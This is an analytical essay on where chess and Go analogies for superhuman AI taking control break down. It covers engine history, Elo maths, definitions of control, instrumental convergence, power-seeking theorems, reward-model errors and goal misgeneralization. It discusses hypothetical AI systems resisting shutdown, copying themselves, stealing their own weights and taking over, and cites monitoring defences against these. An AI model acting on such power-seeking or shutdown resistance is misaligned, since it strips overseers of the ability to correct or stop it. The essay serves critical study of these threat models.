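# Where board-game analogies for losing control to superhuman AI break down

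## What chess and Go engines did, and what it means to be in control

Computer programs now beat every human player at the board games chess and Go. Writers on artificial intelligence often argue from this record that a superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning in the real world) could outplay humanity as a whole and take control of the world from humans. How much of this follows depends on how a board game differs from the world. Judging the argument also requires separating the question of who plays better from the question of who sets the goals, which are easy to confuse in chess.

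### How engines overtook people

An engine is a program that plays a board game, such as Stockfish in chess or KataGo in Go. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) traces the contests between engines and people back to backgammon. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM, played over a hundred games against some of the world's best players in 1991 and 1992. Its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by one point. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a purpose-built chess computer, beat the reigning champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before.

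Computers took almost two more decades to beat a champion at Go. A typical Go position offers around 300 possible moves, and programmers struggled to write a formula that could tell from a position who was winning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo overcame both difficulties and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which beat that version of AlphaGo without learning from any human games. Later that year it announced AlphaZero, which had a similar design. The strongest players of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) were by then programs, and AlphaZero beat top engines in all three games. In 100 games of chess against the Stockfish of the time, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

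People drew lessons about the wider world from these matches almost immediately. Canaan and colleagues collected press reactions, including a *Weekly Standard* article on Deep Blue titled "Be Afraid", which described hypothetical machines that surpass humans in logic and lack all human feeling. Twenty years later, an article on AlphaGo Zero raised concerns about what such a system might do if the military used it.

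### How an engine picks a move

Engines choose moves by search and evaluation. The program generates the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, building a tree of possible continuations. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that turns a position into a number estimating who will win. It then works backwards from those numbers, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and plays the move that comes out highest. Deep Blue ran its search on special hardware and used an evaluation function that human experts had crafted. Stockfish skips branches that cannot affect the choice and evaluates positions with a neural network, which its developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions. AlphaGo focused its search on the lines that its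 networks rated as promising.

A program can learn a good evaluation function through self-play, which means playing very many games against itself. After each game, an algorithm adjusts the program's network to bring its predictions during the game closer to the actual result, and the adjusted network plays the next games. TD-Gammon learned this way. AlphaGo learned from professional games as well as self-play, while AlphaGo Zero used only self-play. Self-play is possible because the rules of a game are enough to simulate it perfectly. AlphaZero reached Stockfish's level at chess after about four hours of this training. According to Canaan and colleagues, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's claim that the later systems started from a blank slate, because their designers had supplied both the rules and the method of tree search. He also pointed out that the system could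 not handle a variation of its game without further training.

### Where the ratings stand

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number from which anyone can compute the score to expect between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 800 points, the exponent is −2, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should take about 99 of the 100 points.

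The highest human chess rating on record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached at his peak. TechSpot puts modern Stockfish at around 3653, which gives it a 771-point lead over Carlsen's peak and an expected score of just under 0.99 per game. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, uses 3700 and calculates odds of a hundred to one, adding that Carlsen's one expected point would almost certainly come from two draws. Stockfish is still improving. Its developers report that version 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 Elo points on version 18.

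These numbers need some care, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. CCRL, a volunteer group that tests chess engines, publishes separate rating lists for different conditions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list for chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 on another, and advises readers to compare several lists. His group was only starting to test version 19. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, one contributor proposes a rule of thumb for converting an engine's rating to the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, by multiplying it by 0.70 and adding 840. This converts 3653 to about 3397, which reduces the lead over Carlsen's peak to about 515 points and the expected score to 0.95. The rule is crude, and the same contributor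 wanted more data over a wider range before extrapolating from such comparisons, so the expected score against Carlsen is uncertain, although the engine is clearly the likely winner. As early as 2014, Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, played two games against Stockfish with a pawn's head start and scored half a point in total.

Engines this strong can still make plain errors. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a position, called a fortress, in which White has extra pieces but cannot break through. A human can easily see that it is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. A reader replied that the developers could probably fix this, but that fortresses are rare and the gain in playing strength has not justified the extra complexity.

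### What a board game supplies

Canaan and colleagues say AI researchers have long been drawn to games because games have a formal representation and a reward that is often explicit and clear. Chess and Go offer more than that, and none of the properties described below is guaranteed outside the game.

- The objective stays fixed. An objective is what a system's makers build or train it to bring about. In chess it is a won game, and neither player can change what counts as one.
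- The rules are closed. They list every permitted action and every outcome in advance, so that nothing outside them counts.
- Both players have perfect information: each sees the whole state of the game and all earlier moves.
- The practice ground is perfect, since a game that a program plays against itself follows exactly the same rules as a game that matters.
- Two sides meet on equal terms, with the same forces (White's first move aside), and nobody else takes part.
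- The stakes are zero-sum, which means that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a general-sum situation both can gain or both can lose.

Removing any of these might benefit an AI system with its own aims, a few people who command AI, or everyone else. To tell who would benefit, we need an idea of benefit that does not assume a game with a winner.

### Control, and whose it is

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even authors who write at length about losing control seldom define control. They propose defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody can control a plan to travel faster than light, because the goal is unattainable, and someone who wins the lottery did not control the win, because the method is unreliable. The goal must also not be a foregone conclusion. Humanity does not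 control the sunrise, because the sun rises without anyone's help.

Much of the literature uses "control" more narrowly, to mean that humans can constrain what an AI system does. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people can still get what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People might be unable to direct a system and still live as they choose, or they might direct it perfectly well while other things they depend on stop working.

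On their account, a party needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and replace those that fail. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans, just as a heating system must cope with a blizzard as well as a mild day. And the people or machines it works through must pursue goals that fit its own. Skill at chess belongs almost entirely to the deciding part of the loop. In chess, sensing and acting are trivial, the pieces go where the player puts them, and the rules set the goal.

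Control also has levels. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy, from operational ones (load this truck) through tactical and strategic ones up to the ideals that the rest serve. A delivery company can reliably get its parcels delivered without deciding how each driver drives, so a lack of control low in the hierarchy does not necessarily mean a lack of control higher up. Control also belongs to a particular party, so the same situation can leave one group in control and another without it.

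A grandmaster playing Stockfish has no plausible chance of winning, so she has no control over that goal. Losing the game doesn't stop her from pursuing any of her other goals, such as winning tournaments against people, earning a living, or quitting chess. Stockfish reliably achieves an objective it did not choose.

Professional chess fits this description fairly well, with one complication. According to TechSpot, the rules forbid engines during play, but professionals rely on them heavily in preparation. Masters now often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both players have checked with an engine and know lead to equality. In the 2018 world championship, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve classical games. Carlsen defended his title once more in 2021, then declined to defend it again, citing a lack of motivation. He shifted his attention to faster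 games and to freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position and makes memorised lines largely useless. He could still set his own goals, and did. But engines had made one old goal, a clear advantage out of the opening, almost impossible for everyone to achieve, and they did this without pursuing any goal beyond winning games.

The grandmaster's other goals are safe because nothing on the board affects them. An AI system that acts in the world could affect things higher in her hierarchy of goals, such as her income, her food supply, or her ability to choose new goals when old ones fail. Her safety therefore depends on the game being isolated from the rest of her life, and it isn't evidence that people are generally resilient when they meet a stronger player.

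For the largest matters it helps to have a separate word. Steering means being the party whose goals decide how large matters turn out, such as whether there is war, who gets the proceeds of new technology, and what kinds of society remain possible. Most people have a good deal of control over their own lives and steer very little on their own. Advanced AI could change who steers, and three outcomes are worth weighing:

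- An AI system steers, in pursuit of aims that no human gave it or would endorse.
- A small group steers through AI. The systems do as they are told, and most people lose their say all the same.
- Steering stays widely shared, with AI doing much of the work and a broad public still able to set and revise the goals.

The boundaries are not sharp. A small group might believe it steers while the systems it relies on determine more and more of what happens, and the public might keep its say over some major issues but lose it over others. The public could also lose its share of control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control even if no AI system gains any, for example when courts are swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. They also discuss accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which economies, cultures and states follow their own incentives and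 drift away from what people want. Such drift would be evidence against shared steering, but it would not show that an AI system or a small group had taken over. Chess cannot model this, because every point one player loses goes to the other.

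## The argument from chess, premise by premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made more of the comparison with chess than anyone else. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider it an "easy call" that humans would lose control of superhuman AI by default. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two other easy calls from the book. The first is that a lottery player will not win, although nobody can predict which numbers the player will choose or which will come up. The second is that an ice cube will melt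 in a glass of hot water, although nobody can predict where each molecule will end up.

Chess adds an example in which the unpredictable thing is a skilled opponent. On the book's website, under the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person would have to be at least as good at chess as Stockfish 17 to predict its moves, yet anyone can predict that it will win. They argue that the smarter AI systems acting in the world are, the harder it is to predict what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

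Getting from there to a loss of human control takes four premises:

1. An observer can predict that a much stronger player will win without predicting its moves.
2. The observer knows the stronger party's goal, or at least knows that the goal requires taking control from humans.
3. The contest is between humanity and AI, and only one of them can win.
4. Superior skill outweighs whatever else humans have on their side, such as numbers, resources and the ability to switch machines off.

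Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out the argument in this form, and they defend some of the premises on grounds unrelated to chess. But the comparison is persuasive largely because premises 2 and 3 follow from the rules of the game. Nobody has to argue that Stockfish is playing to win, or that both sides can't win at once. Outside the game, each premise needs its own support. Someone who gives each of the four premises a probability of 90%, assuming the ones before it, should give all four together a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is a minimum for the conclusion, since she may have other reasons to believe it, but it is far lower than anyone's confidence that Stockfish will win.

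### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky explained premise 1 in *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better, he says, is about how the game ends. He puts most of his probability on the vast set of final positions in which Kasparov has won, taken as a whole. The Elo formula similarly predicts results without using any information about the players' moves.

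An observer can know more about the result of a chess game than about the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in their online answer that nobody, including Stockfish, can work out all the consequences of the rules of chess, and that a stronger player knows more of them. An observer should therefore suspect that she has missed something when a much stronger player makes a move that looks bad. This suspicion is justified only if she knows that the player is skilled and what the player is trying to do. Unpredictability is not enough, since an opponent who picks legal moves at random is also hard to predict and will almost certainly lose.

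A second example in the 2008 essay makes these requirements explicit. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. That confidence requires him to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city well enough. He doesn't need to know where in the city they start.

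Premise 1 is sound as long as the observer has this information. A superintelligence is skilled at planning by definition, but its goal doesn't follow from the definition, and familiarity with the city has no obvious counterpart when the terrain is the whole world.

### The goal that chess supplies

Yudkowsky writes in *Belief in Intelligence* that he knows Kasparov's motivations "within the confines of the chess board". That qualification matters because playing strength is almost useless for predicting what a player will do off the board. No one could have predicted from Carlsen's rating, for example, that he would decline to defend his world title.

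Yudkowsky and Soares's own account of intelligence leaves the same gap. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on the book's website, divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards particular outcomes. (Steering here means any skilled pursuit of an outcome, so Stockfish steers a chessboard.) Prediction has an objective standard. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, they do best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, and good forecasters with the same information end up close together. There is no such standard for choosing where to steer, since two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter, meaning that skill does not determine it.

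On this view, knowing that a system is superintelligent isn't enough to predict what outcome it will steer toward. That outcome could be a world in which people flourish and remain in charge. The other easy predictions each rely on something that fixes the end state: physics for the ice cube, published odds for the lottery, and the rules for chess. A prediction about superintelligence needs something that does the same.

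Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly from training, claiming that "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They use "want" in the sense that Stockfish wants to win: it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits its opponent's mistakes. They also expect training to produce goals that the developers didn't intend, just as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer paused evolution to test the results and make changes. But even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the goals would be strange, achieving them would not necessarily require taking control from humans.

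### From almost any goal to control

The usual way to close this gap is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from being switched off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which opens with the example of a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he wrote, the robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where his list of convergent means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, the argument from chess doesn't depend on knowing the system's goal.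 A system that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips would both do better with more computers, and both would stop making progress if turned off.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and four co-authors, proves a version of this for Markov decision processes. These models specify a list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. The paper examines how often, across many different reward functions, it is optimal for an agent to keep its options open.

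A simple case shows why the answer is "usually". Suppose that an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among k other final states. Draw a reward for each of these k + 1 states at random from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to be the best one, so the probability that the agent has to stay on to reach the best state is

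k / (k + 1).

This is 75% when three states are available to an agent that stays on, and 99% when there are 99. The theorem doesn't need random draws. It applies to any reward function and covers all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, then for a sufficiently far-sighted agent, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger side as the smaller one. The imbalance grows with the number of copies.

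These conditions are closer to chess than to the real world. The agent sees the full state, the environment has a convenient symmetry, and the policy is optimal. Turner and his co-authors cautioned that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli no longer assumed optimality and required only that the same decision procedure could serve many different goals.

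A deeper difficulty is that the share of reward functions that favour staying on is not the probability that a real system has such a goal. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept being switched off. In his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed random goals for the sake of argument and still found less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. Using decision theory, he found a bias towards preserving one's desires, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later on, but no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these biases at best weakly support the case for expecting a catastrophe.

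An agent may want enough power to stay switched on without wanting to take control away from everyone else. Most people want money and good health whatever their other plans are, but very few try to conquer the world. A system that needs few resources for its goal, or whose plans end next week, has little use for conquest. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects that even AI systems with goals unlike ours would mostly seek legal rights and trade their labour for property, because he doubts that any single system will be strong enough to overthrow governments. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* also questions whether an AI system with power would use it against human welfare.

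A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that people rarely attempt conquest because it is dangerous and usually fails, whereas a superintelligence would find it easy and safe. This may be true, but it makes premise 2 depend on premise 4, because whether a system has reason to take control would depend on how easily its skill would let it do so. Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect that many goal-directed systems would favour staying switched on and having more resources. For a system to have reason to take control of the world, its goal probably also has to be large and long-term, and the takeover has to be easy.

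Stockfish is poor evidence about whether a capable AI would resist being switched off. It is extremely good at pursuing its goal and has never resisted, but its search covers only legal chess moves, so it can't look for ways to prevent a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for the off switch in their account of steering, where they say that no human can keep Stockfish from checkmate "short of turning Stockfish off". Omohundro was worried about a robot that plans in the physical world, and games against Stockfish can't show what such a robot would do.

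### Two sides and one winner

Even if a superintelligence does want more resources, it isn't obvious why this should make the world into a game of humanity against AI. According to *How To Become A Centaur*, people have long told the story of AI as man versus machine and imagined the relationship as a zero-sum game of chess.

Several assumptions in this picture need defending. It treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another, although humans disagree with each other and AI systems might too. It assumes that the AI is an agent and that it cares about beating humans. It is also unclear what winning means. An AI system might "win" by having more resources than humans do or by killing everyone, which would be much worse for humans.

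Even in chess, a weaker player can achieve some goals against a stronger one. A beginner who only wants to capture three of Stockfish's pawns, win or lose, has a reasonable chance of succeeding, because Stockfish will give up pawns when this helps it win. Her goal conflicts with Stockfish's much less than it would if she were also trying to checkmate.

Barnett argues that the world is not zero-sum, since specialisation and working at a larger scale bring gains, and that AI systems with their own goals might therefore benefit humans overall. Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). A character, Tessa, discusses the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. She points out that this fails if shipping the goods, or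 checking them for defects, costs more than the trade is worth. She also worries that a superintelligence could build workers it doesn't need to pay, and so have no reason to hire people. She notes that states have often found it more profitable to take land from weaker peoples than to trade with them.

Tessa's points show that gains from trade aren't guaranteed, and some advocates of trade with AI agree. In a discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper about such trade, one of its authors conceded that conditions could change until humans and AI systems had no mutually beneficial trades left. Premise 3 might then be false when superintelligence first arrives and become true later.

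The number of players is just as uncertain. Kraus points out that billions of highly competent AI agents might exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that some of them might want to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to steer any of these agents, so the agents could cooperate and exclude us. This reply assumes that developers fail with all of them. If they succeed with some, those agents will answer to whoever commands them, and a company or a government could win, which is an outcome that a two-player game between humanity and AI doesn't include.

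### Skill against everything else

Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 4 in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*. They note that Carlsen would beat most people even after giving up a rook, so skill can make up for a shortage of resources. Their main idea, though, is "instrumental efficiency". Alice is instrumentally efficient relative to Bob in some domain if Bob can't predict any of the ways she is failing to achieve her goals, though she may still be making mistakes. Carlsen is efficient relative to an ordinary player but not relative to Stockfish.

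They take the idea from financial markets, where the price of a heavily traded share may turn out to be too high or too low, but hardly anyone can predict which. They also imagine advanced aliens estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate won't be exact, but we would be foolish to think the aliens had forgotten how light hydrogen is. Similarly, anyone who thinks of a clever trick to beat a superintelligence should assume that it has thought of the trick too.

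This is good advice, but it doesn't establish premise 4, because someone who can't spot an opponent's mistakes isn't certain to lose. A perfect chess player with only a king left cannot win, and almost nobody can outguess the stock market, but the market doesn't control the world. Efficiency can also have gaps, such as the fortress positions that Stockfish misjudges. Yudkowsky and Soares end their discussion by imagining a superintelligence "that would prefer you gone", which assumes that it has that goal.

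Yudkowsky's story is aimed at people who deny that anything could be much smarter than a human. Its main character, Mr. Humman, is a small-town chess player who believes he belongs to the "top tier" and that no top-tier player is really better than another. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi. Another character, Tessa, tells him that this would require a rating of about 2330 against Assi's 2400. The Elo formula does give an expected score of 0.40 for a 70-point deficit. After losing, Humman offers to team up with Assi and cover the master's weaknesses.

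Humman insists that a single number can't capture a player's strength, since everyone has strengths and weaknesses. Tessa replies that ratings work because skill is mostly transitive. If one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. Someone with more talent and practice tends to play better in most kinds of position, so Humman's particular strengths help little against Assi.

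Assi's own explanation is more cautious. He grants that Humman surely knows many things that he doesn't, but not about chess. He says one player can simply be better than another at chess because chess is a smaller universe than the Earth. This is a strange concession in a story meant to support a conclusion about the Earth. Tessa extends the argument beyond chess with claims that have little to do with the game. She says a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than humans, split into many copies that share what they learn, improve its own design, and build better bodies than ours. The story is a good answer to Humman, but whether superior skill would outweigh everything else depends on Tessa's claims about speed, copying and engineering.

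Kraus doubts that intelligence amounts to power. In the book's takeover scenario, an AI system steals a copy of itself and gains access to biology labs. He suggests a defence for each step, such as better security at AI companies and labs, or cheap language models that constantly check a more powerful system's memory and messages. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a tension in the book's view of knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some results of evolution are unpredictable however clever the observer is, but they expect a superintelligence to understand DNA well enough to design new life forms. Both claims could be true if more thought can solve some biological problems but not others. But someone would have to show this for each problem, and a chess rating isn't evidence for it.

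*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post, tries to avoid the difficulty by defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. Anything more intelligent than all humans together then controls events by definition. The post illustrates the effect of a skill gap with the video game Dota 2, in which ratings run up to about 14,000. It supposes that every 1,500 points triple a player's odds of winning, so a player 12,000 points above an average one would have odds of 6,561 to 1 (3⁸). These odds still describe a match with fixed rules and a definite winner. The definition doesn't help much either. It makes premise 4 true, but it also makes it much harder to know whether anyone will ever build something intelligent in that sense, because a system could far exceed humans at nearly every cognitive task without meeting the definition.

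### When a difference breaks an analogy

Most differences between chess and the world don't matter to the argument. Philosophers of science have worked out that a difference matters when it removes something the conclusion depends on. Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science*, written in the 1960s, distinguishes the similarities between two domains from the relations within each domain, which are typically causal. People once argued that the Moon might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, it is a large, solid, round body warmed by the Sun. But life on Earth depends on air and water, and the Moon has no breathable air and no seas, so the argument fails. The Moon is also grey, but that difference is harmless because life on Earth doesn't depend on the planet's colour.

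Paul Bartha made the test more explicit in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*. Someone who argues by analogy must say how the known features of the familiar case connect to the feature that interests her. She must also have reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. A difference defeats the analogy if it breaks that connection.

In chess, a large advantage in skill leads to a win because the objective is fixed, the rules are closed, information and practice are perfect, and the sides start equal. The opponent loses because the game is zero-sum. Without a known objective, an observer can predict that a superintelligence will succeed, but not at what. If its interests partly overlap with ours, its success does not imply our failure. Hidden information and imperfect practice weaken the connection between skill and success by an amount that varies with the task. Open rules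 could help either side, since a superintelligence could use strategies that no human has thought of, and humans could switch it off or refuse to build it.

Refuting the chess analogy removes one reason to accept the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat civilisation if they quickly came to rival it in population and resources. This argument doesn't rely on superhuman skill, so objections to the chess comparison don't affect it.

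Comparisons that make the problem look easier have to pass the same test. Yudkowsky and Soares answer some of these by listing ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy or improve themselves. Kraus suggests the reply that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI has mostly been developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. That history is reassuring only if whatever made the assistants harmless would still be present in a superintelligence.

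## Who chooses the objective

Chess players choose their moves, but other people decide what counts as winning, and their rules have changed. Stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, is a draw today. In England from about 1600 until the early nineteenth century, a player who stalemated the opponent lost. An engine built for the old English rule would avoid some positions that Stockfish scores as level, but greater playing strength wouldn't help either engine determine which rule was better.

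### What a game settles for its players

*What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) defines game-playing as trying to bring about a particular state of affairs while following rules that forbid some of the easier ways of doing so, such as carrying a golf ball to the hole. The player accepts these rules only because there would be no game without them. In chess, the player tries to reach a position in which the opponent's king is trapped. She could physically slide a knight along a diagonal to get there, but she would not win, because winning requires reaching the position by legal moves.

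Suits therefore distinguishes the position on the board from the win, and both of these from the activity of trying to win. People often care most about the activity. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, describes playing racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. He tries hard to win each game, yet he thinks it would be reasonable to turn down free lessons from a professional, because lopsided games would be less fun. He calls this striving play, in which a player takes up the goal of winning for a while for the sake of the struggle. (Nguyen rejects Suits's definition as a complete account of games, since some role-playing games seem to contain no obstacles, but he keeps it as a description of one kind of play.)

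Stockfish makes no decision like the one about lessons. Its developers gave it the legal moves and the position to aim for, and only the people who run it have reasons for playing. Someone who plays against it for practice can lose every game and still get what she wanted. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to achieve them. In their terms, the player is the entity and Stockfish is part of her system.

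Games also make goals unusually easy to apply. Nguyen writes in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* that games offer "value clarity", meaning that players know exactly what they are trying to do and, afterwards, how well they did. Outside games, he cares about his children, his philosophy, rock climbing and good food, and has no precise way to weigh a day's work against a trip to the aquarium. Game designers can provide clarity because a game's goals are artificial and usually separate from the rest of life.

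Problems start when someone adds a scoring system to an activity that already has goals. In one of Nguyen's examples, Disney introduced leaderboards for its hospitality workers. Productivity and the injury rate both rose, and the workers called the system the "electronic whip". Nguyen's later paper *Value Capture* (2024) describes the general pattern. People with rich or still-developing values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning. Step counts, citation rates and grade averages can all have this effect. A chess engine has no existing values for a score to displace. But anyone who wants to train a machine to serve ordinary human purposes has to turn those purposes into some kind of score.

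### Changing an engine's objective

An engine's objective takes up very little of its code. The program scores a finished game as, say, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If a programmer multiplies these scores by −1, the same search plays to lose, on the assumption that the opponent is trying to lose too. That would be the only change needed if the search could always reach the end of the game. It usually can't, so the programmer also has to change the evaluation function, which is harder.

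Birchfield (2021), in *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, told a forum of chess programmers about Badfish, a version of Stockfish modified to try to lose. One member recalled an older engine, Andworst, whose author had inverted its evaluation, and said he couldn't even draw against it because it always lost. Others thought Badfish was bad at losing. One said it was all right at not winning but not good at forcing its opponent to win.

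Uri Blass explained that a player who wants to lose does better by playing well at first, reducing the opponent to a couple of pawns, and then using the extra pieces to force the opponent to give checkmate. He posted a game against a program that moves at random, in which White acquired a second queen and then manoeuvred until a black pawn delivered mate on move 65. H. G. Muller agreed that the opposite goal does not need the opposite evaluation, because a large material advantage is useful for both winning and losing for most of the game. He gave a second example from Nim, in which players take sticks from heaps. The right strategy is the same whether taking the last stick wins or loses, until only one heap has more than one stick.

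This is a small case of instrumental convergence. It also shows how little competent play reveals about a player's objective. Anyone who watched only the first half of Blass's game would probably have concluded that White was trying to win.

People disagree about how far the same search carries over to games where the aim is to lose. When Allbert, in *Variant Playing Engines*, asked for programs that play two such variants, Muller replied that playing them well takes a completely different engine and method of search. Yet *Chess Variant Engines* lists antichess among the games that Fairy-Stockfish, a descendant of Stockfish, can play. According to Lichess' *Antichess* page, a player wins antichess by losing all her pieces or being stalemated, and must capture whenever she can. The developers of Fairy-Stockfish report very high playing strength in almost all the variants it supports. So a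 specialised search may well do better at losing, but an ordinary one can pursue the new objective.

Users of Fairy-Stockfish can have it play a new game without editing the program. They define the game in a short text file, which the engine loads. Fairy-Stockfish's *Custom Variants* page shows how to do this, with an example that replaces the bishops with pieces that move like a bishop or a knight.

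People can also use the engine's output for a different purpose without changing its objective. *Worse Chess* (ecrucru, 2018) presents an adapter that has an ordinary engine rank several moves and then plays one of the worse ones. In a sample game, Stockfish takes nine moves to checkmate a copy of itself with the adapter attached. Both copies search for good moves, but the person who connected the adapter chose how one copy's results would be used.

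A commenter in an online debate about whether a superintelligence would trade with people pointed to more everyday signs that users are in charge of Stockfish. Users can rewind a game, set one copy against another, play just to capture its pawns, or use the program mostly to analyse their games against people at their own level. The commenter rightly called this a weak consideration about superintelligence, since users have these powers because the program runs on their computers and considers only chess moves. Still, it is a fair reply to anyone who cites Stockfish as a machine that has taken control from people.

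### How training shapes a general system's objective

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. A trained language model has no line of code that states its objective, so nobody can reverse its objective by editing that line. If the model has a consistent aim, that aim came from training.

Developers begin by training the network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. They can state this objective exactly, but it isn't what they want from an assistant. They then train the network on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its own answers. In the standard version of that last step, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

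P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula for scoring answers is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of players and human choices between them in place of games. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

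In chess, the rules determine who won, so the result can't be wrong. A reward model estimates which answer certain people would pick. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training such a model on comparisons made by about 40 hired contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the human judge with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. That removes the disagreement, but a program can pass its tests and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

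Errors in the score directly affect the model's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes an example. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising their code, along with the sign of a second term that kept the text fluent. They had told their human judges to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent, explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it finished. The same mistake in a board-game engine would take a moment to correct, but they had to train the model again.

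A correct score doesn't guarantee that an AI learns the intended objective either. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a simple video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not have taught the agent which one its designers intended.

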